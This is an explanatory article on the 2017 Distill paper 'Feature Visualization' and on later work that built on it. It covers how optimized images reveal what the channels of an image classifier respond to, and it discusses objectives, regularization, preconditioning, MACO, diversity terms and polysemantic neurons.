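# "Feature Visualization" (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) and its methods

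## What the article asks of a network

*Feature Visualization*, by the Google researchers Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, is an article about a way to find out what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. It was published in the online journal Distill on 7 November 2017. The method is to construct a picture, step by step, that makes one chosen part of the network respond strongly, and then to look at the picture. This method predates the article, which explains the details that decide whether it works, compares the remedies that other researchers had proposed for its faults, and adds a few new ones. Olah drafted most of the text, Mordvintsev wrote the code that all the experiments are built on, and Schubert made an appendix with a picture for every channel of the network they studied.

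### The network and its parts

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "banana" or "school bus". The classifier in the article is GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet challenge and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. The challenge had 1,000 classes, and its 2013 training set held 1.2 million images. GoogLeNet takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and passes it through 22 layers of weights to produce 1,000 scores.

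Most of these layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, and applies each filter at every position of its input. At each position, the filter computes a weighted sum of the values it covers, and the layer replaces negative sums with zero. The result is called an activation. A filter applied at all positions is called a channel, and each position in a channel is a neuron. Many of the article's examples come from a block of layers called "mixed4a", which has 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions according to Szegedy and colleagues, which makes about 100,000 neurons. Since a channel uses the same weights everywhere, its neurons respond to the same pattern in different places.

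Training sets the filters' weights, so nobody designs the filters by hand. GoogLeNet has about 6.8 million weights, and none is labeled. According to Google Research (2017), in a blog post published the same day as the article, the pictures suggest that early layers detect edges and later layers detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert begin by separating two kinds of question that researchers ask about such a network. Feature visualization is used to find what sort of input makes a part of the network, such as a channel, respond. Attribution is used to explain the network's response to a particular input, for example by finding which regions of a photograph led to the answer "dog". It usually produces a saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made such maps by computing how much the class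 score would change with a small change to each pixel of a photograph, then shading each pixel by the size of that number. A saliency map uses this derivative once to mark up an existing picture, while feature visualization uses the same kind of derivative hundreds or thousands of times to make a new one. The terms were not yet settled in 2017, and some older papers use "feature visualization" for what is now called attribution.

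### Building an image from noise

For any image, one can compute how fast a given activation would rise or fall if a single pixel value became slightly larger. The list of these rates for all pixel values is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Pass it through the network and read off the activation of the chosen part.
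3. Compute the gradient, working backwards from that activation through the layers to the pixels.
4. Change every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Return to step 2 with the changed image.

In the notation of a later survey, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, each round is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

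where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $a$ the activation and $\epsilon$ the step size. Training works with the same machinery, except that there the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay frozen and the image changes.

Suppose a unit only computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $a(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ for every image, so each round of gradient ascent adds a little more of $w$, and the image comes to look like the filter. For a unit deep in the network, the gradient depends on the image and has to be recomputed each round. The final picture reflects the combined effect of many layers, which nobody could work out from a single set of weights.

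The idea goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who named it activation maximization. They looked for the image $x^*$ that solves

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x),$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$ and $\theta$ stands for the fixed weights. The condition $\|x\| = \rho$ holds the overall magnitude of the image constant, since otherwise one could raise many activations simply by turning up the contrast. They began with random pixels, rescaled the image after every step, and stopped when the activation hardly rose any more. Their networks were small, and the images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. From nine random starts, most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern, which surprised them, because nothing in the mathematics guarantees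 it. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels the runs no longer agreed, and Erhan and colleagues doubted that a unit in a high layer would still have one simple picture once images grew larger.

Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the classes of an ImageNet classifier. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) then made such pictures famous with DeepDream. In *Inceptionism*, they turned noise into recognizable bananas, but only after they required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The 2017 article also needs some constraint, because without one the five steps above mostly yield noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a human viewer.

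### Five objectives

The loop can maximize any number computed from the network, and the choice of number determines what the picture shows about the network. *Feature Visualization* lists five choices. In the formulas, $n$ is the layer, $x$ and $y$ are the position, $z$ is the channel, $k$ is the class, and a colon means "all values".

| Objective | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | `layer_n[x,y,z]` | What activates this channel at this one position? |
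| Channel | `layer_n[:,:,z]` | What activates this channel anywhere in the image? |
| Layer (DeepDream) | `layer_n[:,:,:]²` | What does the layer as a whole respond to? |
| Class logit | `pre_softmax[k]` | What is evidence for class k? |
| Class probability | `softmax[k]` | What makes class k likely, given all the other classes? |

Most of the images in the article come from the channel objective. A channel has one activation for each position, but the optimization needs a single number. Lucent, a software library for making these images, takes the mean over all positions, according to its documentation, *Native Objectives*. An image therefore scores well when the pattern fills it, so channel visualizations tend to repeat one motif across the frame. The neuron objective confines the pattern to the region that can influence one position, because pixels outside that region have a gradient of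 zero and do not change.

The layer objective squares each activation $a$. The derivative of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the derivative of $a$, so a neuron with activation 3 contributes three times as much to the gradient as an equally sensitive neuron with activation 1. Each step therefore strengthens what the layer already detects. Mordvintsev and colleagues usually started from a photograph instead of noise, and described the result as a feedback loop in which a cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more like one, the bird-sensitive neurons respond more strongly, and after enough rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky.

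"Feature Visualization" does not present its list of objectives as complete. It mentions, for example, model inversion, which looks for an image that reproduces the activations of a given photograph in order to learn what information a layer keeps and discards.

### Logits or probabilities

The last two rows of the table look almost interchangeable, and in practice they give different pictures. A logit is the raw score $z_k$ for class $k$. The softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

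$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that optimizing logits gave images of better visual quality than optimizing probabilities. The standard explanation is that optimization can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of other classes, without adding evidence for the class itself. For example, if two classes have logits (2, 2), each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the first logit to 4 brings the first class's probability to $e^4/(e^4+e^2)$, or about 0.88. Lowering the second logit to 0 instead gives $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, which is the same value, because only the difference between the logits matters. With 1,000 classes there are 999 other logits to lower, and an image that lowers them need not look like anything recognizable.

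Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason in 2013. They tried both objectives and reported that the images from probabilities were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) optimizes the scores before the softmax for the same reason, in both convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

The 2017 article offers a rival account, namely that the softmax function is simply hard to optimize through. The derivative shows how that could happen:

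$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k \left( \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x} \right).$$

If noise gives all 1,000 classes about the same probability, the factor $p_k$ in the gradient is about 0.001, which makes the first steps a thousandth of the size they would otherwise be. The usual fix is to optimize the logarithm of the probability, $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, whose last term is called LogSumExp. The same images maximize it, but its gradient doesn't contain the factor $p_k$. "Feature Visualization" reports that this worked no better than optimizing the raw probabilities. That counts against the rival account, at least the version in which tiny gradients are the whole problem, although the article reports it only from experience and gives no measurements.

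Nguyen and colleagues suspect instead that badly scaled optimization, not the influence of the other classes, spoiled the early attempts with probabilities. They report that optimizing the logarithm of the probability worked well in their previous work, which restricted the search to pictures that a separate image-generating network could produce. *Feature Visualization* notes that probabilities become a sound objective under so strong a constraint, so the two findings are compatible. A generator of realistic pictures plausibly leaves few ways to suppress the other 999 classes except by drawing the object.

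Maximizing a logit also has a drawback, because it doesn't necessarily make the class more probable. In the example above, raising both logits from 2 to 4 improves the logit objective but leaves the probability at 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, will probably also strongly activate the output for "impala". An objective has to take the other classes into account to show what distinguishes the two animals for the network.

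### Optimized images or photographs

A much simpler way to find out what a channel responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the channel most. Erhan and colleagues considered this in 2009 but noted that it is unclear how many photographs to keep and how to combine them, and that it is hard to tell by inspection which part of each photograph caused the response.

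The second difficulty, which is central to the 2017 argument, is that things occur together in photographs. If a unit responds to pictures of baseballs, the cause could be the ball, the red stitching, the grass or the glove, and more pictures of baseballs will not show which. An optimized image begins as noise, and each step changes it only in ways that raise the activation, so there is no reason for things that merely accompany the cause to appear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show four units from mixed4a for which the photographs suggest one answer and the optimized image another: baseballs versus stripes, animal faces versus snouts, clouds versus fluffiness, and buildings versus sky.

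*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) later put the claim more strongly, saying that optimization "establishes a causal link" because everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. *Curve Detectors*, a related article in Distill, uses the same reasoning to argue that certain neurons detect curves rather than something correlated with curves. This reasoning does show that a pattern is enough to activate the unit, under whatever constraints the optimization imposed, but it does not show that the pattern is what activates the unit in ordinary photographs. The four cases in *Feature Visualization*, which its authors selected, do not test that either.

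Nguyen and colleagues describe a case where optimized images led to a prediction about photographs, and a test confirmed it. They constructed images that made a captioning network output the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images contained branches but no birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch and erased the bird. The caption still mentioned a bird.

The method removes correlations that the network does not rely on. When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized images for the class "dumbbell", the results showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The arms remained because the network had apparently learned to treat them as part of a dumbbell, so they contributed to its response. A person looking at photographs of weightlifters could not have told whether the network relied on the arms or ignored them.

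Optimization is also more flexible than dataset search. It can show how an image would have to change for a second neuron to activate as well, or how one feature develops during training, without relying on a fixed collection of photographs to include suitable examples. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still prefers optimization to dataset search, partly because the dataset may lack informative images.

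*Feature Visualization* acknowledges that photographs have some advantages over optimization. A search returns many different examples, whereas optimization generally gives one extremely positive image and, with the sign reversed, one extremely negative image. It may therefore show only one of several unlike things that a unit responds to. Photographs also cover the whole range of activation, including what excites a unit moderately or barely, which matters because a network in use seldom meets an input that drives a unit to its maximum. A search also always returns real photographs, whereas optimization with nothing added to it returns noise. *Zoom In* accordingly uses the optimized image to find what causes a neuron to fire, and photographs to see how the neuron behaves in practice and whether a second kind of stimulus also activates it.

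## How the optimization is made to give a readable image

Unconstrained optimization produces noise that is mainly high-frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of different widths. Low-frequency waves make up its broad areas of light and color, and high-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size does not prevent the noise. A long run brings out some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominates the picture. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image. CaffeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labels it "bell pepper", but a person can recognize nothing in it.

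### Where the noise comes from

The noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a network to make mistakes no person would. If the loop starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of random pixels, a slight change can make the network label it "ostrich". Part of the reason is that small changes across many pixels add up. In a unit that computes a weighted sum of GoogLeNet's 150,528 input values, moving every value by 0.01 in the favorable direction raises the sum by about 1,500 times the average size of a weight. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write that high-frequency patterns appear less often in networks that withstand adversarial examples, which supports the connection.

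Models other than classifiers also have this weakness. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for a model that predicts human brain activity. Their images for a face-selective region produced a predicted response about four times as strong as a natural photograph of a face did. They interpret these images as adversarial "super-stimuli", not as typical examples of what the region responds to.

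The architecture of the network also contributes. Many convolutional layers have a stride of 2, meaning that the filter moves two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example with a uniform image of 16 by 16 pixels and a filter of 2 by 2 weights, three of them 1 and one −1. At stride 2, each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output at that pixel is that weight. One pixel in each 2 by 2 block therefore has a gradient of −1, and the other three have 1. A step along this gradient adds a regular grid to the uniform image.

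Pooling layers, which shrink the image by summarizing small windows, have a similar effect. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so only that value's position receives any gradient. Average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly across the window.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought strides and pooling were an important part of why high-frequency patterns appear, but admitted, "We don't fully understand why these high frequency patterns form". *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) later measured the effect in gradients used for saliency maps. In ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network, the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling operation. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so the architecture produces the effect even without training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. Filtering out high frequencies improved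 saliency maps less for a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another through attention, and Muzellec and colleagues suspect a different cause there. Their measurements confirm the 2017 suspicion about gradients, but they do not show how much of the noise in a finished visualization comes from this source.

### From no constraint to real photographs

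*Feature Visualization* orders the methods for producing a readable image by how strongly they restrict the image. With no restriction, optimization produces an adversarial example. The strongest possible restriction allows only photographs from the dataset, which brings back the misleading correlations of dataset search. Three families of methods lie between these extremes.

**Frequency penalties** act on the noise directly. One can subtract a penalty $R(x)$ from the activation and maximize

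$$a(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced total variation for this purpose in 2015. It measures how much neighboring pixels differ, so a checkerboard has a large penalty and a smooth gradient of color a small one.

Another option is to blur the image slightly at every step. Blurring multiplies the strength of each frequency by a factor below 1, which is smaller for higher frequencies. A gradient step on a penalty proportional to the squared strength of each frequency does the same, so blurring is a form of frequency penalty. Both methods also weaken real edges, because a sharp jump from dark to light requires high frequencies. In 2016 Mike Tyka used a bilateral filter instead, which mainly averages pixels of similar value and so preserves edges better.

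**Transformation robustness** means randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each optimization step. Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced random shifts, or jitter, with DeepDream in 2015. If $\tau$ is a random transformation, the objective becomes the average activation over all of them, $\mathbb{E}_\tau[a(\tau(x))]$. In a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel, a one-pixel shift swaps the light and dark squares, so a pattern that raised the activation before the shift may lower it afterwards. The same shift hardly changes a large curve or an eye. Even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a method that suppresses high frequencies.

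The transformations weaken the response. Fel and colleagues measured this on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, using the 2017 article's method. The images reached a logit of 3.2 with the transformations and 12.4 without them, although the images made without them resembled photographs less.

**Learned priors** replace simple rules with a model of what real images look like. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and others trained a generator $G$, a network that turns a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. They then searched for the $h$ that maximizes $a(G(h))$ instead of optimizing the pixels directly.

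Methods that use a learned image generator give the most photorealistic images, but it is hard to tell what comes from the network under study and what from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues observe that simpler methods often scatter pieces of a bell pepper over the image, and they ask whether the network learned the whole vegetable or only local features such as shiny green skin. A generator that has learned to draw whole peppers will make the picture coherent in either case.

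### Optimizing frequencies instead of pixels

Some earlier researchers altered the gradient instead of the image. Audun Øygard blurred the gradient in 2015, and Mordvintsev normalized its frequencies in 2016. Both methods slow the buildup of high frequencies, but these still appear if the gradient consistently points toward them. Olah recognized this approach as preconditioning, a standard optimization technique. "Feature Visualization" describes its treatment of preconditioning as probably its biggest technical contribution.

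The direction of steepest ascent increases activation the most per unit of distance, so it depends on how one measures distance between images. With the usual Euclidean distance, it is the gradient. If distance is the largest change to any pixel, the steepest direction moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, which increases the high frequencies. "Feature Visualization" instead measures distance in coordinates that remove the correlations typical of photographs.

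In the notation of Fel and colleagues, the image is

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z).$$

Here $z$ holds one adjustable complex number for each frequency, and $w$ holds fixed positive weights. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ builds the image from its frequencies. The network still receives $x$, but the loop now changes $z$.

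Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the activation with respect to the image's component $\hat{x}_f$ at frequency $f$. Since $\hat{x}_f = w_f z_f$, the gradient with respect to $z_f$ is $w_f g_f$. A plain gradient step of size $\epsilon$ changes $z_f$ by $\epsilon w_f g_f$, and converting this back into a change of the image multiplies it by $w_f$ again:

$$\Delta \hat{x}_f = w_f \, \Delta z_f = \epsilon \, w_f^2 \, g_f.$$

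If $w_f = 1/f$, for example, a component with ten times the frequency changes 100 times less for the same gradient. The article, however, uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. This roughly cancels the first factor of $w_f$ but not the second, so the ratio is about 10.

The software is close to this illustration. In code adapted from Lucid, the library that accompanies the article, ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, sets

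$$w_f = \frac{\sqrt{HW}}{\max\left(f, \; 1/\max(H,W)\right)},$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image and $f$ is in cycles per pixel. The numerator is the same for all frequencies, and the lower limit in the denominator prevents division by zero for the image's average brightness. Lucent, a version of Lucid for another programming framework, also has a default exponent of 1 for this decay. In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, the frequencies along one axis run from 1/128 to 1/2, so their weights differ by a factor of 64. The adapted code also draws the starting values of $z$ with the same spread at every frequency, which means that the high frequencies are weak even in the initial noise.

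The weights have this form because the strength of a frequency in photographs is roughly proportional to $1/f$. Values of $z$ of equal size therefore produce an image with a roughly natural balance of frequencies. The Fourier transform also removes correlations between pixels if the correlation between neighbors is the same everywhere in the image.

The Fourier transform does not remove correlations between colors. A pixel with a high red value in a photograph usually has high green and blue values too. "Feature Visualization" measures these correlations in the training set and removes them with a Cholesky decomposition, which writes the 3 by 3 covariance matrix of the colors as $\Sigma = LL^\top$, where $L$ has only zeros above its diagonal. If $u$ contains three uncorrelated values with variance 1, the color $Lu$ has covariance $\Sigma$. The optimization therefore adjusts $u$, and a plain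 gradient step of size $\epsilon$ changes the color by $\epsilon LL^\top g = \epsilon \Sigma g$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the color. This favors color changes that are common in photographs.

The code by ryanholbrook uses singular value decomposition to compute a different square root of the matrix $\Sigma$, but any matrix $M$ with $MM^\top = \Sigma$ gives the same plain gradient step. With the values in that code, overall brightness moves about 13 times as far as the balance between red and blue for the same gradient. A sigmoid function then maps the results to the valid range from 0 to 1.

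### The published recipe

Unless it says otherwise, the article combines preconditioning with transformation robustness. Its images come from 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, in Fourier coordinates with decorrelated colors. Each step applies the following transformations in this order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Jitter it by up to 16 pixels.
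3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Jitter it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that preconditioning made the images look much better and develop faster, and that adding the transformations improved them further. They gave no scores and noted that it is difficult to compare the methods fairly because each needs its own settings.

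"Feature Visualization" leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also changes which picture the search reaches. The paper reports that ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it is still converging, very slowly, and might reach the same picture with enough steps. But preconditioning seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even with all other regularizers switched off, which suggests that it also affects the result.

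*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a follow-up by Mordvintsev, Nicola Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah, explains that a change of coordinates leaves the local optima where they are but can have two effects. It can make the search easier, and it can change the size of each optimum's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points that lead to it. The follow-up also applied the method to style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. Style transfer had worked poorly on most networks outside the VGG family, and the new coordinates made it work on a network that had previously given unattractive results.

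The two explanations are compatible. A run of 2,560 steps ends before it converges, when slow-moving frequencies have had little time to grow, so a difference in speed is enough to change the final image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, which still optimized frequencies in 2025, says only that doing so may alter the basins of attraction.

### Deeper networks and MACO

The Fourier method slows the high frequencies but does not exclude them, which became a problem with newer networks. In 2023, Fel and colleagues used the method on a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and compared the images' average spectrum with that of the ImageNet training photographs. The optimized images had much more energy in the high frequencies. This did not happen with older networks such as VGG. They tentatively suggest that the weights $w$ no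 longer hold back the high frequencies when a network is very deep.

Their remedy, called MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), is stricter. Each frequency has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets all magnitudes to their average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet and optimizes only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}).$$

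MACO optimizes only the phase of the image's Fourier transform and keeps the magnitude fixed, because experiments found that people recognize objects mainly by phase. This halves the number of values to optimize and prevents noise from adding energy at high frequencies. MACO runs for 256 steps and needs only two transformations, added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. Unlike preconditioning, fixing the magnitude makes most images unreachable, so it restricts the result rather than only speeding up the search.

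Fel and colleagues compared the methods on 500 class visualizations for each of three networks. Their plausibility score is the distance between a visualization and photographs of the same class, measured in the network's internal activations. FID, a standard score for generated images, compares the whole set of visualizations with a set of photographs. They also computed a transfer score for six other classifiers, which is the percentage of visualizations that the classifier assigns to the intended class.

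| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier method | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Fourier method | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| Transfer, range over six classifiers | MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |
| | Fourier method | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |

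MACO did better on every comparison. The first two scores are better for images that resemble ImageNet photographs, and MACO copies its magnitudes from such photographs, so the transfer scores are stronger evidence. Fel and colleagues also optimized pixels directly, using the same ten transformations as the Fourier method. This did somewhat worse than the Fourier method on five of the six plausibility and FID comparisons and slightly better on the sixth, so preconditioning brought only a modest gain on these networks.

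They then tested whether the images help people predict a network's behavior. They recruited 191 participants online and analyzed the data of 174, after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that more strongly activated the network's output for a certain class. One group had MACO images of that class as a guide, another had MACO images with unimportant regions made transparent, a third had images from the Fourier method, and a control group had none. Each person answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes on each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

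The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with MACO images as with no visualization, and about twice as high with the partly transparent version. For the Fourier method, the published estimates imply odds about 1.3 times as high as in the control group. That difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the images may still have helped a little. The study covered only class outputs, on networks other than GoogLeNet, so it did not test the channel images that make up most of the 2017 article. The choice of photographs and covered regions also matters. In a pilot study with 42 people, the control group answered 83% of the questions correctly without any visualization, and the researchers then changed where they placed the squares to make the task harder.

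Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well. If a network relies on a spurious feature, a picture that reveals it may need frequencies unlike those of natural photographs, which their method, MACO, cannot produce. Such a picture would also score worse on their measures.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize the neurons behind a classifier's decision. Newer methods aim for images closer to real photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations that real images produce inside the network, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* samples images from a diffusion model, which generates them by gradually removing noise.

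## What the article's examples show about neurons, and the practice it set

An optimized image is one input that strongly activates a channel, but the channel may also respond to inputs that look quite different. For example, the output for "dog" should respond both to a close-up of a dog's face and to a whole dog in profile. *Feature Visualization* calls these different kinds of input "facets" and warns that a single optimized image may show only one of them.

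Most of what "Feature Visualization" reports about neurons comes from a handful of channels chosen as illustrations. Examples chosen this way can prove that a kind of channel exists, such as one with several unrelated facets, but they can't show how common it is.

### Optimizing several images at once

Other researchers had already tried to bring out more than one facet. In 2015, Wei and colleagues recorded a network's activations over the whole training set, grouped similar ones into clusters and optimized an image for the center of each cluster. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) started the optimization for each facet from an average of 15 photographs instead of from noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, starting from real images had limited success. Drawing varied examples from a learned image generator worked very well but was tricky to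 do.

The 2017 article instead optimizes several images together and adds a diversity term to the objective, which is higher when the images differ. Mordvintsev introduced the term and Olah refined its use. It relies on the Gram matrix, which the authors borrowed from style transfer. For one image, the entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i] \cdot \text{layer}_n[x,y,j].$$

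Each diagonal entry measures how strongly one channel responds overall, and an off-diagonal entry is large when two channels respond strongly at the same positions. Because the sum runs over all positions, moving a pattern within the image leaves the matrix unchanged, so two images don't count as different just because the same eye appears in different places.

The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images. If $g_a$ is the matrix of image $a$, written as one long list of numbers, the cosine similarity of images $a$ and $b$ is

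$$s_{ab} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{|g_a| \, |g_b|}.$$

It is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if no entry is nonzero in both. The diversity term adds up these similarities and reverses the sign, so that it rises as the images become less alike:

$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} s_{ab}.$$

Suppose there are two images and a layer with two channels. The first image activates only the first channel, with an activation of 1 at four positions, so its matrix is

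$$G_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

- If the second image has the same matrix, the cosine similarity is 1. The sum counts the pair twice, as $s_{12}$ and as $s_{21}$, so the term is −2.
- If the second image activates only the second channel, the matrices do not overlap and the term is 0.
- If the second image activates both channels at the same four positions, all its entries are 4. The similarity is then 16/(4 × 8) = 0.5, and the term is −1.

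Activations in this network are never negative, so 0 is the highest possible value. The images can't quite reach it if the matrices come from the chosen channel's layer, because every image has to activate that channel.

The optimization maximizes a diversity term together with the usual activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that this term can take other forms, and that they did not yet understand the benefits of each.

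### What the chosen channels show

The diversity term changed the interpretation of channel 143 in mixed4a. The ordinary optimized image contains two eyes and edges that curve downward, which suggests that the channel responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upward. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore revised their guess to fur texture. Photographs that activate the channel broadly supported this guess. One showed a spoon with a texture and color similar to dog fur, which the first guess would not have predicted.

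Other channels have related facets. The diversity term produced four different curved shapes for channel 97 of mixed4a, and several kinds of ball for channel 9 of mixed5a, a later layer.

The diversity term also weakens the main argument for optimized images, that everything in them is there because it raises the activation. With the term, a detail may appear only because it makes the images differ. The article reports that unrelated details such as eyes can arise this way, and that the images may differ in unnatural ways. For channel 9, the term does not clearly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls, as one might want. Because the term can add unrelated details, the absence of a detail is better evidence than its presence. If an image without eyes still activates channel 143 strongly, eyes are not necessary for strong activation, whereas an eye in one of the varied images may be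 an artifact.

Channel 55 of mixed4e responds to both animals and cars, and its varied images show cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues returned to this channel in 2020 and reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Because the optimized images contain separate, recognizable parts of cats and cars (whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts), they argue that the channel does not detect a subtle property that the two share. They call such neurons polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* had described similar mixtures in layers close to a network's output. For one unit there, the optimization often produced the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever its starting point.

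One channel like this is enough to show that not every channel has a single meaning. Such channels also make the connections between channels harder to interpret. As Olah and colleagues point out, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The article doesn't count how many channels are polysemantic. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) report in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that many GoogLeNet neurons lack a clean meaning, but they don't give a count either. They say they used GoogLeNet because its neurons seem unusually meaningful, which they couldn't explain. GoogLeNet was therefore a favorable choice, and the article's examples may be weak evidence of how readable other networks are.

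*Curve Detectors* later used the diversity term to argue that certain neurons have only one meaning. Optimization with the term still always produced curves. This is strong evidence that no other stimulus excites the neurons about as much as curves do, but they could still respond weakly to something else. To check for weaker responses, Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, hand-labeled more than 800 photographs without seeing how strongly each activated one of these neurons. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that neuron's average output. The authors attribute the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

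### From neurons to directions

If a channel can respond to both cats and cars, a combination of channels may be a better thing to visualize. At each position, a layer with 512 channels produces 512 activations, which define a point in a space with one axis per channel. *Feature Visualization* calls this space "activation space". A weighted combination of channels is a direction in it. To visualize a direction $v$, the optimization maximizes the weighted sum $\sum_i v_i a_i$ instead of a single activation $a_i$.

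This raises the question of whether the axes are more meaningful than other directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found no distinction between individual units in high layers and random combinations of them. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, carries the meaning.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this by counting. They took a layer of AlexNet, an earlier classifier that they had trained on photographs of places, and counted the different visual concepts that its units matched. They then applied a random rotation $Q$ to the layer's output $f(x)$ and counted again. The rotation does not affect what the network can compute. If $g$ is the rest of the network, one can undo the rotation before the next layer:

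$$g(Q^\top Q f(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

After the rotation, the number of different concepts fell by 80%. It should have stayed about the same if any direction were as meaningful as an individual unit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, reports a significant drop in both networks tested. Training therefore seems to align some concepts with individual units.

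Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say their experience is broadly consistent with both findings. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than individual neurons did. They give no numbers, and they chose the random directions in their figure because these were interpretable. The figure therefore shows that meaningful random directions exist, while the evidence that they are rarer comes from Bau and colleagues. Their 80% comes from another network and is based on a count of distinct concepts from a prepared list, so it doesn't measure how much rarer such directions are in GoogLeNet. A direction that matches nothing on the list, or repeats a concept, adds nothing to the count.

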